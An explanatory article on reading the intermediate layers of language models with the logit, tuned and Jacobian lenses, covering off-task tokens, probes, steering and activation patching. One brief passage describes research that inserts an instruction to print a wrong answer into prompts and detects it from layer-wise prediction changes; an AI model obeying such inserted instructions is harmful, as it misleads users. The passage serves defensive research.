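# Reading the Intermediate Layers of Language Models: Off-Task Tokens and the Planning of Upcoming Words

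## What happens between the input and the next word

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word or word fragment at a time. It passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers. The model uses only the numbers from the last layer to predict the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, translate the numbers from the middle layers into a ranked list of words. They call this list a readout, and they call a method that produces one a lens. The oldest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The tuned lens followed in 2023 and the Jacobian lens in 2026.

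Readouts from middle layers often include words that are neither in the text so far nor plausible as the next word. Some of these may be errors in translating the layer's numbers into words. Others may name something the model is working out, or a word it will write several words later, in which case the model has in some sense chosen that word early. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the numbers are and how the model turns them into a word.

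### One sentence through the layers

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for looking inside language models, uses the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" as an example. A model takes in the sentence as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Short common words are usually one token each, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four, and other models split the text differently. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that nostalgebraist studied, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

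The model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This vector has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2. GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. From then on, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. At the bottom of the stack of layers, the stream at "of" encodes little more than the token's identity.

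A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feedforward block, and both work by addition. If h(ℓ) is the vector at some position after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the output of the attention block and m(ℓ) that of the feedforward block. Applied layer after layer, the rule makes h(ℓ) the sum of the original token vector and everything that all layers up to ℓ have added. This way of looking at the model comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

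Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. A head at "of" compares the vector there with the vectors at that position and each earlier one, and converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then adds up transformed copies of those vectors in proportion to the weights. No head can take anything from a later position. The token "of" is the same in other sentences, so any information about the Colosseum in the stream at "of" must have arrived through attention, perhaps by way of the positions in between.

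The feedforward block processes each position separately. It projects the position's vector into a wider space, often four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and feedforward blocks as often transforming it and retrieving stored facts. On that account, the step from "Colosseum" to "Rome" could well depend on a feedforward block.

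Current models normalize the vector before each block and again after the last one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the common version subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and some other models skip the subtraction. Both versions remove most of the effect of the vector's length, so the information is in its direction.

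Then comes the unembedding matrix, usually written W_U. It has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is as long as the residual-stream vector. The model multiplies a token's row with the final normalized vector, entry by entry, and sums the products. The total is that token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

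p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Rome", 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Italy". The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between the logits. The program then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

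The last step happens at every position. The model computes a prediction after "The" and "city" as well as after "of", but the program does not use the earlier predictions when it extends the text. Because no position receives anything from later ones, adding a token does not change the earlier vectors. Many tokens later, the layers above 20 can still fetch what layer 20 added to the stream at "city". The architecture therefore allows a model to store a word that it is not about to write, but this does not establish that models do so.

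### Scoring a middle layer against the vocabulary

The vector keeps its size all the way up the stack. In the largest GPT-2, the output of the 12th layer has 1,600 entries, like the output of the last, and W_U will accept any 1,600 numbers. That makes the operation possible, though hardly sensible. The better reason for trying it lies in the addition. Leaving normalization aside, the final vector is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up. For a model with L layers, then,

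W_U h(L) = W_U h(ℓ) + W_U × (everything that layers ℓ+1 to L add)

The first term on the right is the result of scoring layer ℓ directly, and it is a running subtotal of the final logits. Ferrando and colleagues use the same arithmetic to measure each attention head's and feedforward block's direct contribution to a token's score. The logit lens treats the subtotal as a prediction, which amounts to setting every later contribution to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

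nostalgebraist offers two reasons to expect the subtotal to be interpretable. A layer that only adds to its input leaves that input in place unless changing it helps during training, so the layers tend to keep using the same coordinates. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small revisions over a single big one.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue from the architecture instead. The unembedding matrix can only take weighted sums, so anything it extracts must lie along the same direction in every context. There are also far more tokens than dimensions (50,257 against 1,600 in GPT-2), so tokens cannot all have directions at right angles to one another. Words with related meanings therefore come to share directions, which would make them rise together in a readout. As evidence, they trained a small transformer on division modulo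 97 with a nonlinear output stage in place of the unembedding matrix. It reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear classifier on the same internal states reached only about 20 percent. Linear structure did appear in some other training runs, so a nonlinear output stage allows it without requiring it.

The argument is weaker for a middle layer than for the last one. A middle layer's hidden state goes next to the attention heads and feedforward blocks above it, each with its own input weights. Those weights may detect "Rome" along a different direction from the row for "Rome" in W_U.

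A toy example shows how applying the unembedding matrix to a middle layer can give the wrong word. Let the residual stream have two entries, and let the unembedding row for "Rome" be (1, 0) and the row for "cheese" be (0, 1). Suppose the middle layers store Rome as (0, 1), and the last layer adds (1, −1) whenever it finds that pattern. The final vector is (0, 1) + (1, −1) = (1, 0), and the model correctly writes "Rome". Applying the unembedding matrix to the middle layer gives "cheese", even though no information is missing and every layer has only added to the stream. In the original post, nostalgebraist raised the general worry that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, yet applying the unembedding matrix halfway up would give nonsense.

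Real models are less extreme than that, but they have plenty of room for something similar. Elhage and colleagues found that the token vectors and unembedding matrices of larger models were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other purposes. Much of a middle state may therefore lie in dimensions that have little effect on W_U's output. W_U still produces a score for each of the 50,257 tokens from any vector, even random noise, so there is always a top-ranked token.

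### Off-task tokens

An off-task token is one that ranks high in a middle-layer readout but is neither the next output token nor part of the text the model is reading or writing at that point. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to count to five and introspect, and the readouts contained "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

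The definition also includes words that were candidates for the next position but were not output, and these need little explanation. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" high, but the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". "Steward" may simply have been one of these candidates.

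Other tokens need more explanation. Imagine that a readout at "of" in the Colosseum sentence, taken halfway through the layers, contained "Garland", "Italy", "Roma" and "Vatican". This list is invented, though nostalgebraist did get "Garland" from GPT-2's early layers and called it weird nonsense. "Garland" looks like a fault of the readout, like "cheese" in the toy case. "Italy" could be a concept the model holds or computes on its way from the building to the city. "Roma" might be the right concept under its Italian name, and if such words turn up often, they raise the question of whether the model computes in some particular language. "Vatican" might be a word for later, if the model is going to continue "Rome, not far from the Vatican".

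All of these attributions are uncertain. "Italy" might equally be a word the model will produce later, since "Rome, Italy" is a natural continuation, and "Vatican" might only reflect an association with Rome. Even "Garland" could reflect real information in coordinates that the matrix decodes incorrectly. The ranked list looks the same in every case, so distinguishing these explanations requires comparing several lenses on the same state, testing many prompts, or running an experiment that changes the state.

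### Present or used

Suppose a shopper walks into a supermarket with a list in her pocket, and "eggs" is on it. Reading the list shows that the word is there, but not whether she buys eggs because of it, since she may already know what she needs and never take the list out. To find out, one would have to remove the list, swap it for another customer's, or add "butter" in large letters, and then check what she buys.

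Readouts and probes are both ways of reading the list. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to predict some property from a model's internal state, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. High accuracy shows that the information is available in the state, but not that anything later in the model depends on it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established.

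Probes and readouts can also give different results because they measure the state along different directions, so a word missing from a readout may still be present in the state. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, through its training and found that a probe could recover whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output or any intermediate readout expressed it.

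Three kinds of intervention correspond to tampering with the list. Ablation removes something. To erase a direction w from a state h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h − (h·w / |w|²) w

Steering adds a direction v, scaled by a chosen strength α, to the state h, giving h + αv. A negative α weakens the direction. Activation patching replaces the state at one layer and position with the state from a run on a different prompt. If the output changes in the expected way, the state helped produce it. A word counts as planned only if it is present in the state before the model writes it and changing it there changes what the model writes.

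Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with the Colosseum sentence. They ran the model on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower and took the layer-20 state at "Tower", where the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they put that state into the Colosseum run at the same layer, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". So the state contained enough information to change the answer. But because they replaced the whole vector, the result does not show that the part read out as "France" or "Paris" caused the change. Testing that would require intervening on the direction for one of those words alone.

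A model can contain information that has very little effect on its output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open at a given point, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Erasing the depth direction did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1.

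However, further interventions inside the attention computation indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. As Barez and colleagues note, a model may hold the same information twice or reach the same answer by another route.

Positive results can also be hard to interpret. A steering vector can change several things at once, or produce the expected behaviour through pathways that the model does not ordinarily use, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Sharma and colleagues could attribute the effect they saw to the link between the two brackets because cutting a random link did almost nothing. A claim that a direction represents a planned word needs a similar control, using a random vector of the same size.

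## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens needs nothing except the model itself. To read the residual-stream vector h at some layer and position, a researcher stops the computation there, applies the model's final normalization, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U and turns the scores into probabilities:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The model performs the same operations on the output of its last layer, so the readout there is the model's prediction. At an earlier layer, the readout is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

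Suppose the residual stream has two entries and the vocabulary has three words. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "wall", (0, 1) for "orange" and (−1, 0) for "the", and the state at a middle layer is h = (2, 1). Without normalization, the logits are 1×2 + 0×1 = 2 for "wall", 0×2 + 1×1 = 1 for "orange" and −1×2 + 0×1 = −2 for "the". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which give probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. "Wall" ranks first, so anyone who looked only at the top word would miss the state's component along "orange".

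### First results on GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, a 48-layer model, as it processed part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The top words in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses that matched the right part of speech or style but little else. The guesses improved in later layers. Not every token went through all of these stages.

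After "an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor"), but later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was first "million" and then a comma, though the text continues with "billion". By the middle layers, the word the model finally ranked first was usually already near the top.

The readouts almost never showed the token the model had just read. nostalgebraist had expected them to shift gradually from resembling the input in early layers to resembling the output in late ones, but the input disappeared after the first layer. This suggested that GPT-2 immediately converts what it reads into predictions, then refines them in the remaining layers.

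In one test, the first sentence of the text was about what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma". The text ended partway through the second sentence, after the repeated words "when people say", and GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma". This was puzzling because the model needs some record of the word to copy it, yet "plasma" ranked low at the final position until the very last layers.

In an addendum, nostalgebraist followed the rank of each input token through the layers, as two commenters had suggested. Many input tokens stayed in the hundreds or thousands, far too low to appear in a list of top words but well above the average rank of about 25,000 for a token placed at random among 50,257. The claim that the model discards its input was therefore too strong. The first "plasma" in the text held its rank strikingly well. Nostalgebraist guessed that the model might keep rare words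 available for copying this way, but some other rare tokens did not fit that explanation.

### Failures on other models

The logit lens did much worse on several models that came out in 2021 and 2022. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted almost nothing useful from GPT-Neo, a family of open models. It helped somewhat to run the model's last layer on the intermediate state before unembedding it. But Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 when they tried this version on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

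BLOOM and OPT-125M showed a different fault. In more than half of their layers, the top word was often the token the model had just read. This input echo is the opposite of what happened in GPT-2, so the same formula extracted different information from different models. An echoed token is part of the text, so it is not off-task, but it pushes other content down the list.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the same tokens:

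D(p ‖ q) = sum over the vocabulary of p(token) × log₂(p(token) / q(token))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Suppose a model's final output gives "Rome" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, while a lens gives each of them 0.5. With the final output as p, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. Swapping p and q changes the result to about 0.74 bits.

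The bias of a lens is the divergence between its average token probabilities and those of the final output, with both averages taken over a whole dataset. A lens that was uncertain in the early layers could still have zero bias if its average probability for each token matched the final output's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

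A bias of that size makes it hard to treat successive readouts as the model revising its prediction in response to evidence. If a lens always gives a certain word too little probability at layer 10, we can predict before seeing the text that its probability will rise in later layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that in Pythia-6.9B's early layers, the logit lens gave the most frequent tokens far too little probability on average, and that this error shrank with depth.

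Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to several properties of the residual stream. The later layers' additions have a nonzero average, so stopping early leaves out a constant that the unembedding matrix may depend on. A few entries of the vector also vary enormously in some layers but not others. In Pythia 12B, two of these entries appear at layer 4. Even with those two removed, which entries vary together still changes steadily from layer to layer. This drift is a milder form of the toy case in which the middle layers stored "Rome" in the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to "cheese".

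### A translator for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for these differences before it applies the unembedding matrix. Each layer ℓ gets its own translator, made up of a matrix A(ℓ) and a constant vector b(ℓ):

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A(ℓ) h + b(ℓ)))

The vector b(ℓ) stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers, and A(ℓ) converts layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the last layer. In the "Rome" example, a matrix that swaps the two entries turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which changes the readout from "cheese" to "Rome".

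If A(ℓ) leaves every vector unchanged and b(ℓ) is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues start training from these values. They run the model on ordinary text with its weights fixed, and adjust A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to reduce the KL divergence from the model's final output to the tuned lens's distribution. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in all. A full set of translators took less than an hour to train on one machine with eight GPUs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses both lenses to compare models of up to 3 billion parameters, and includes the logit lens case as a check on its own translators.

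The translator is trained to match the model's own output. If the model wrongly predicts "Paris" where the text has "Rome", the translator learns to produce "Paris". A translator trained on the true next words could learn to predict text in ways the model does not, and the readout would then partly reflect what the translator learned about text.

Keeping the model's unembedding matrix also makes the translators fairly small. For the largest GPT-2, A(ℓ) has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, about 2.6 million, whereas each new unembedding matrix would have about 80 million. The total number of parameters grows if translators are also trained for points outside the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) covers about six points in every layer, including the attention and feedforward blocks. A set of ordinary translators for all of those points would be nearly half the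 size of the model.

Translators can still work after some further training of the model. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference.

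### How much the translators improve

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens across models of up to 20 billion parameters. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports how often the top word in the readout matched the actual next token for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, numbered here from 0. The test used 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
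| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The last row is the model's own accuracy. The gain peaks at 8.2 percentage points at layer 6 and vanishes at the last layer, which needs no translation. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a larger difference. Accuracy in decoding the middle layers was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the unembedding matrix alone and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens. In one completion, the logit lens showed how the model gets from "best" to "worst" only in layers 9 to 11, while the learned lens showed it six layers earlier.

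The tuned lens also had much lower bias. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, its average probability for each token matched the final output even in the early layers where the logit lens was far off. But this is close to what the tuned lens is trained to do. A translator that reproduces the final output on each text will also reproduce it on average, whether or not the middle layer already contains that prediction.

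Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. Belrose and colleagues found the direction in a layer's states whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then repeatedly found the next most influential direction at right angles to those already found. They then removed these directions inside the model by replacing the state's component along each with its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens were largely those that most affected the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

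So the lens was not relying on information that the model ignores. But suppose the lens relies on a direction that represents a planet, and the model uses that planet to work out a colour. The experiment would give the same result whether the readout showed the planet or the colour.

### Skipping ahead to the answer

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which makes it more likely to give the colour. Suppose again that the stream has two entries, and that the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Mars" and (0, 1) for "red". A middle layer holds (1, 0), and the layers above use it to work out the answer, ending at (0, 1). The logit lens at the middle layer correctly gives "Mars". But if this happens often enough in the training text, the tuned lens's translator learns to swap the entries, and its readout becomes "red".

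The same swap corrected the readout in the "Rome" example, where the middle layer already held the answer in different coordinates. In this case, the layer holds only an intermediate step toward the answer. The KL divergence is equally low in both cases, so the training does not distinguish between translating a state and predicting what later layers will do with it. Either or both could explain the earlier appearance of "worst" in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*.

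*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, describes the problem in terms of regression. When the model's intermediate state represents basketball, for example, a fitted linear map gives the best guess about the final layer. That guess includes whatever usually follows from basketball, even if the model has not computed it yet. The Jacobian lens, covered in the next section, avoids much of this problem by measuring the effect of a very small change to the state.

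Gurnee and colleagues observed the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They number layers by percentage of the model's depth. On one prompt, the answer was "red" and the unspoken intermediate step was "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" lower on the list, if it appeared at all. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and later "red" above it.

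An answer that appears early in a tuned-lens readout is weak evidence that the model chose it early. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the translator picks up early signs of what kind of word is coming and then outputs the most likely word of that kind. If so, the state at layer 38 might show only that the answer will be a colour, and the tuned lens's "red" may be correct by chance.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known concept that appeared neither in the prompt nor in its predicted output. They checked how high each lens ranked the concept at any layer. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall, and it recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, one testing associations and the other poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the position they examined was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that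 predicts the next token was unlikely to show anything else.

Some of the tuned lens's advantage in early layers comes from the vector b(ℓ), which is the same whatever text the model is reading. It can improve the average prediction, for instance by favouring common words, without adding information about the particular state. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the matrix A(ℓ) was practically the identity, and removing b(ℓ) made the readouts nearly the same as the logit lens's. Some of the rise from 3.0 to 9.0 percent at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small may also come from b(ℓ), though Balogh did not test it separately.

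### Which lens to use

The tuned lens is the better choice for questions about the output, such as how close a middle layer is to the final prediction or when that prediction stops changing. Gupta and colleagues checked one such use by activation patching. They took states from runs in which a model had to label a sentence "positive" or "negative" and put them into runs on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

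In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, that depth closely matched the layer at which the tuned lens first put all the valid options at the top. They did not match in Llama 3 8B, partly because the readouts also contained "neutral", which was not a valid option. So the tuned lens can be a good guide to when a model narrows down its answer, but even this use needs to be checked on each model.

Changes in the prediction from layer to layer can also reveal unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues inserted an instruction to print a wrong answer into prompts for Pythia 12B, and tried to detect the instruction from how the probabilities of the possible answers changed across the layers. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a simpler detector that used a middle layer's vector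 without any lens also scored 1.00.

The logit lens is more useful for unspoken steps, despite its age. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the later part of Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, it showed much of what the Jacobian lens showed, and they still recommend it in practice. It works less well in earlier layers. It requires no training, so researchers can use it for a first look at any model whose weights are available.

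Barez and colleagues describe both lenses as mainly estimating which token is likely to come next. Neither is built to find a word that the model will write later. At the end of a line of verse, a model might already have stored a rhyme word, but the next token is usually a line break. On such a prompt, Gurnee and colleagues got whitespace from the tuned lens. The logit lens can show a stored word there if the state represents it in the same direction that the last layer uses to output it. Looking for later words more directly requires a lens that covers future positions, such as the Jacobian lens, or a probe trained to predict later tokens, such as Future Lens.

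## The Jacobian lens: reading what a model may say later

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It estimates how a small change to a layer's state would affect the model's output, both at that position and later in the text. A word can therefore rank high in the lens's readout even if it has almost no chance of coming next.

### A small change and its effects

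A very small change to the state at layer ℓ and position t passes through the layers above to the final vector at position t. Attention can also carry it to later positions, but never to earlier ones. If the change is small enough, its effects are close to linear, so doubling the change roughly doubles its effects, and the effects of two changes roughly add up. The Jacobian is the matrix that records these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes as entry j of the layer's state increases and the state's other entries stay the same.

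Suppose the state has two entries, and the layers above turn (x, y) into (y, x + y²). Raising x by 0.01 raises the second output by 0.01 and leaves the first unchanged. Raising y from 1 to 1.01 raises the first output by 0.01 and the second by about 0.02. At y = 1, the Jacobian therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 2). On another prompt, where y = −1, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, −2). The average of the two matrices has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Averaging cancels the part that depends on the prompt and leaves the part common to both prompts, which swaps the two entries.

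Gurnee and colleagues take this average over many prompts and pairs of positions:

J(ℓ) = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual-stream vector at position t after layer ℓ, and L is the last layer. The result is one fixed square matrix per layer, which stands in for everything above that layer. The rest of the readout uses the model's own final steps:

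J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

The toy example for the logit lens had the state h = (2, 1) and the unembedding rows (1, 0) for "wall", (0, 1) for "orange" and (−1, 0) for "the". If J is the matrix that swaps the two entries, then J h = (1, 2). Without normalization, the logits are 1 for "wall", 2 for "orange" and −1 for "the", or probabilities of about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. The top word is now "orange" instead of "wall", although the state is the same.

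If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J approaches the identity in the last few layers, and the two lenses give almost the same readouts there.

### Why average over prompts and positions

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both a general disposition to say a word and how the model is using the represented content in that prompt. Suppose a state represents a spider. If the prompt is a question about how many legs the animal has, strengthening that representation makes "eight" more likely. In a text about fabrics it might favour "silk", and in a story about someone's fears it might favour "spider" itself. Over many contexts, the particular uses favour different words, while "spider" keeps coming up, so averaging should bring out the word that names the content. Averaging works less well if one use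 is very common. If "salt" is usually followed by "and pepper", the average may well include some "pepper".

The average over later positions matters because models often retrieve information before they use it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan, including "basketball", at the token "Jordan". Nothing in the text so far shows that the sentence will need a sport, and "basketball" is a poor guess for the next word. But strengthening "basketball" at "Jordan" makes the word more likely five tokens later, after "of". A Jacobian that covers later positions captures that effect.

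### Estimating the matrix

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. They computed the derivatives by backpropagation, which training uses to work out how each weight affects the error. One backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer and starting position at once, so each prompt takes as many backward passes as the residual stream has entries. Each pass sums the effects on all positions, but no position can affect an earlier one, so the result for position t covers only t and later positions. Using a sum instead of an average makes the matrix's values larger, but the final normalization removes the difference.

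Estimating the lens requires no labeled concepts or trained translator, and a small corpus is enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens estimated from 10 prompts beat both older lenses at finding unspoken concepts, and more prompts brought modest gains. Nanda and two collaborators used 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They also tried four prompts on the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

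The standard lens for Sonnet 4.5 differs from the formula by measuring effects on the output of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the last layer mostly adjusts next-token probabilities and has less to do with meaning.

A variant of the lens holds the attention weights fixed. Normally, changing a state can alter both how strongly later positions attend to it and what they copy from it. Fixing the weights leaves only the change in what is copied. This variant sometimes produced directions with a stronger effect on the output. Replacing the mean across prompts with the median made little difference.

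These checks cover a single large model. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found that the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 in all 11 layers it compared, even after a refit on 150 sequences.

### The same prompt through two lenses

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" overtake it at layer 25. "Spiders" names what the model needs to identify, though it would be an odd next word after "has".

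This example is one hand-picked prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on the six sets of prompts with unspoken concepts described earlier. The J-lens did best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and associations, and larger for translation, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelled words.

The J-lens, however, was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Even the logit lens came closer to the model's final output through most of the network. This is expected, since the J-lens averages over later positions and is not fitted to the output. Its readout is therefore a poor guide to the model's next token, except in the last layers.

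### Swapping two words inside a state

The J-lens also gives every token a direction in each layer, which researchers can use to change a state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score of a token w, including the normalization step:

score of w = (d(w) · h) / r

The vector d(w) combines the token's unembedding row, the learned scale of the final normalization and J. The number r, the root mean square of the entries of J h, is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on how far the state h extends along each token's direction. In the toy example, the middle-layer direction is (1, 0) for "orange" and (0, 1) for "wall".

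Gurnee and colleagues use these directions, without the learned scale, to exchange one word for another. This lens-coordinate swap is the main intervention in their experiments. They put the directions of the two words side by side as the columns of a matrix V, then work out how much of each direction the state contains:

c = V⁺ h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the combination of the two directions that comes closest to h. They then exchange the two numbers in c and write the difference back into the state:

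new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ(c) is c with its two entries exchanged. Suppose the state is (2, 1, 5) and the two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Then c = (2, 1) and σ(c) = (1, 2), so the difference is (−1, 1). Multiplying by V gives (−1, 1, 0), and the new state is (1, 2, 5). The 5 stands for everything else in the state, which the swap leaves alone.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the directions of two words usually overlap. Let the two directions be (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and let the state be (3, 1, 5). The dot products of the state with each direction are 3 and 4, which count the overlap twice. The correct coordinates are 2 and 1, since 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 0). Swapping these coordinates gives the new state (3, 2, 5).

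The swap moves strength that is already there, so if neither word is present, both coordinates are close to zero and almost nothing changes. Researchers can also strengthen the swap by multiplying the difference by a factor α. In one series of tests, doubling the strength raised successful swaps from 76 to 101 out of 192.

In three Claude models of different sizes, swaps along J-lens directions changed the model's answer as intended more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. On two-step facts, removing the J-lens direction for the unspoken concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Nanda still expects errors in the directions to matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing an inexact direction removes only part of the concept, and a stronger intervention to compensate also adds more of the error to the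 state.

### Three ranges of layers

The readouts in Sonnet 4.5 change twice with depth. Gurnee and colleagues took 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by percentage of depth. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. In the middle band, from there to about layer 92, they often contain abstract content. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call these three ranges "sensory", "workspace" and "motor", by analogy with a theory of how the human brain makes information widely available.

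Several measurements change at about the same depths:

| Measurement | Below about 38% | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token across positions | Near chance | Highest | Falls toward chance |

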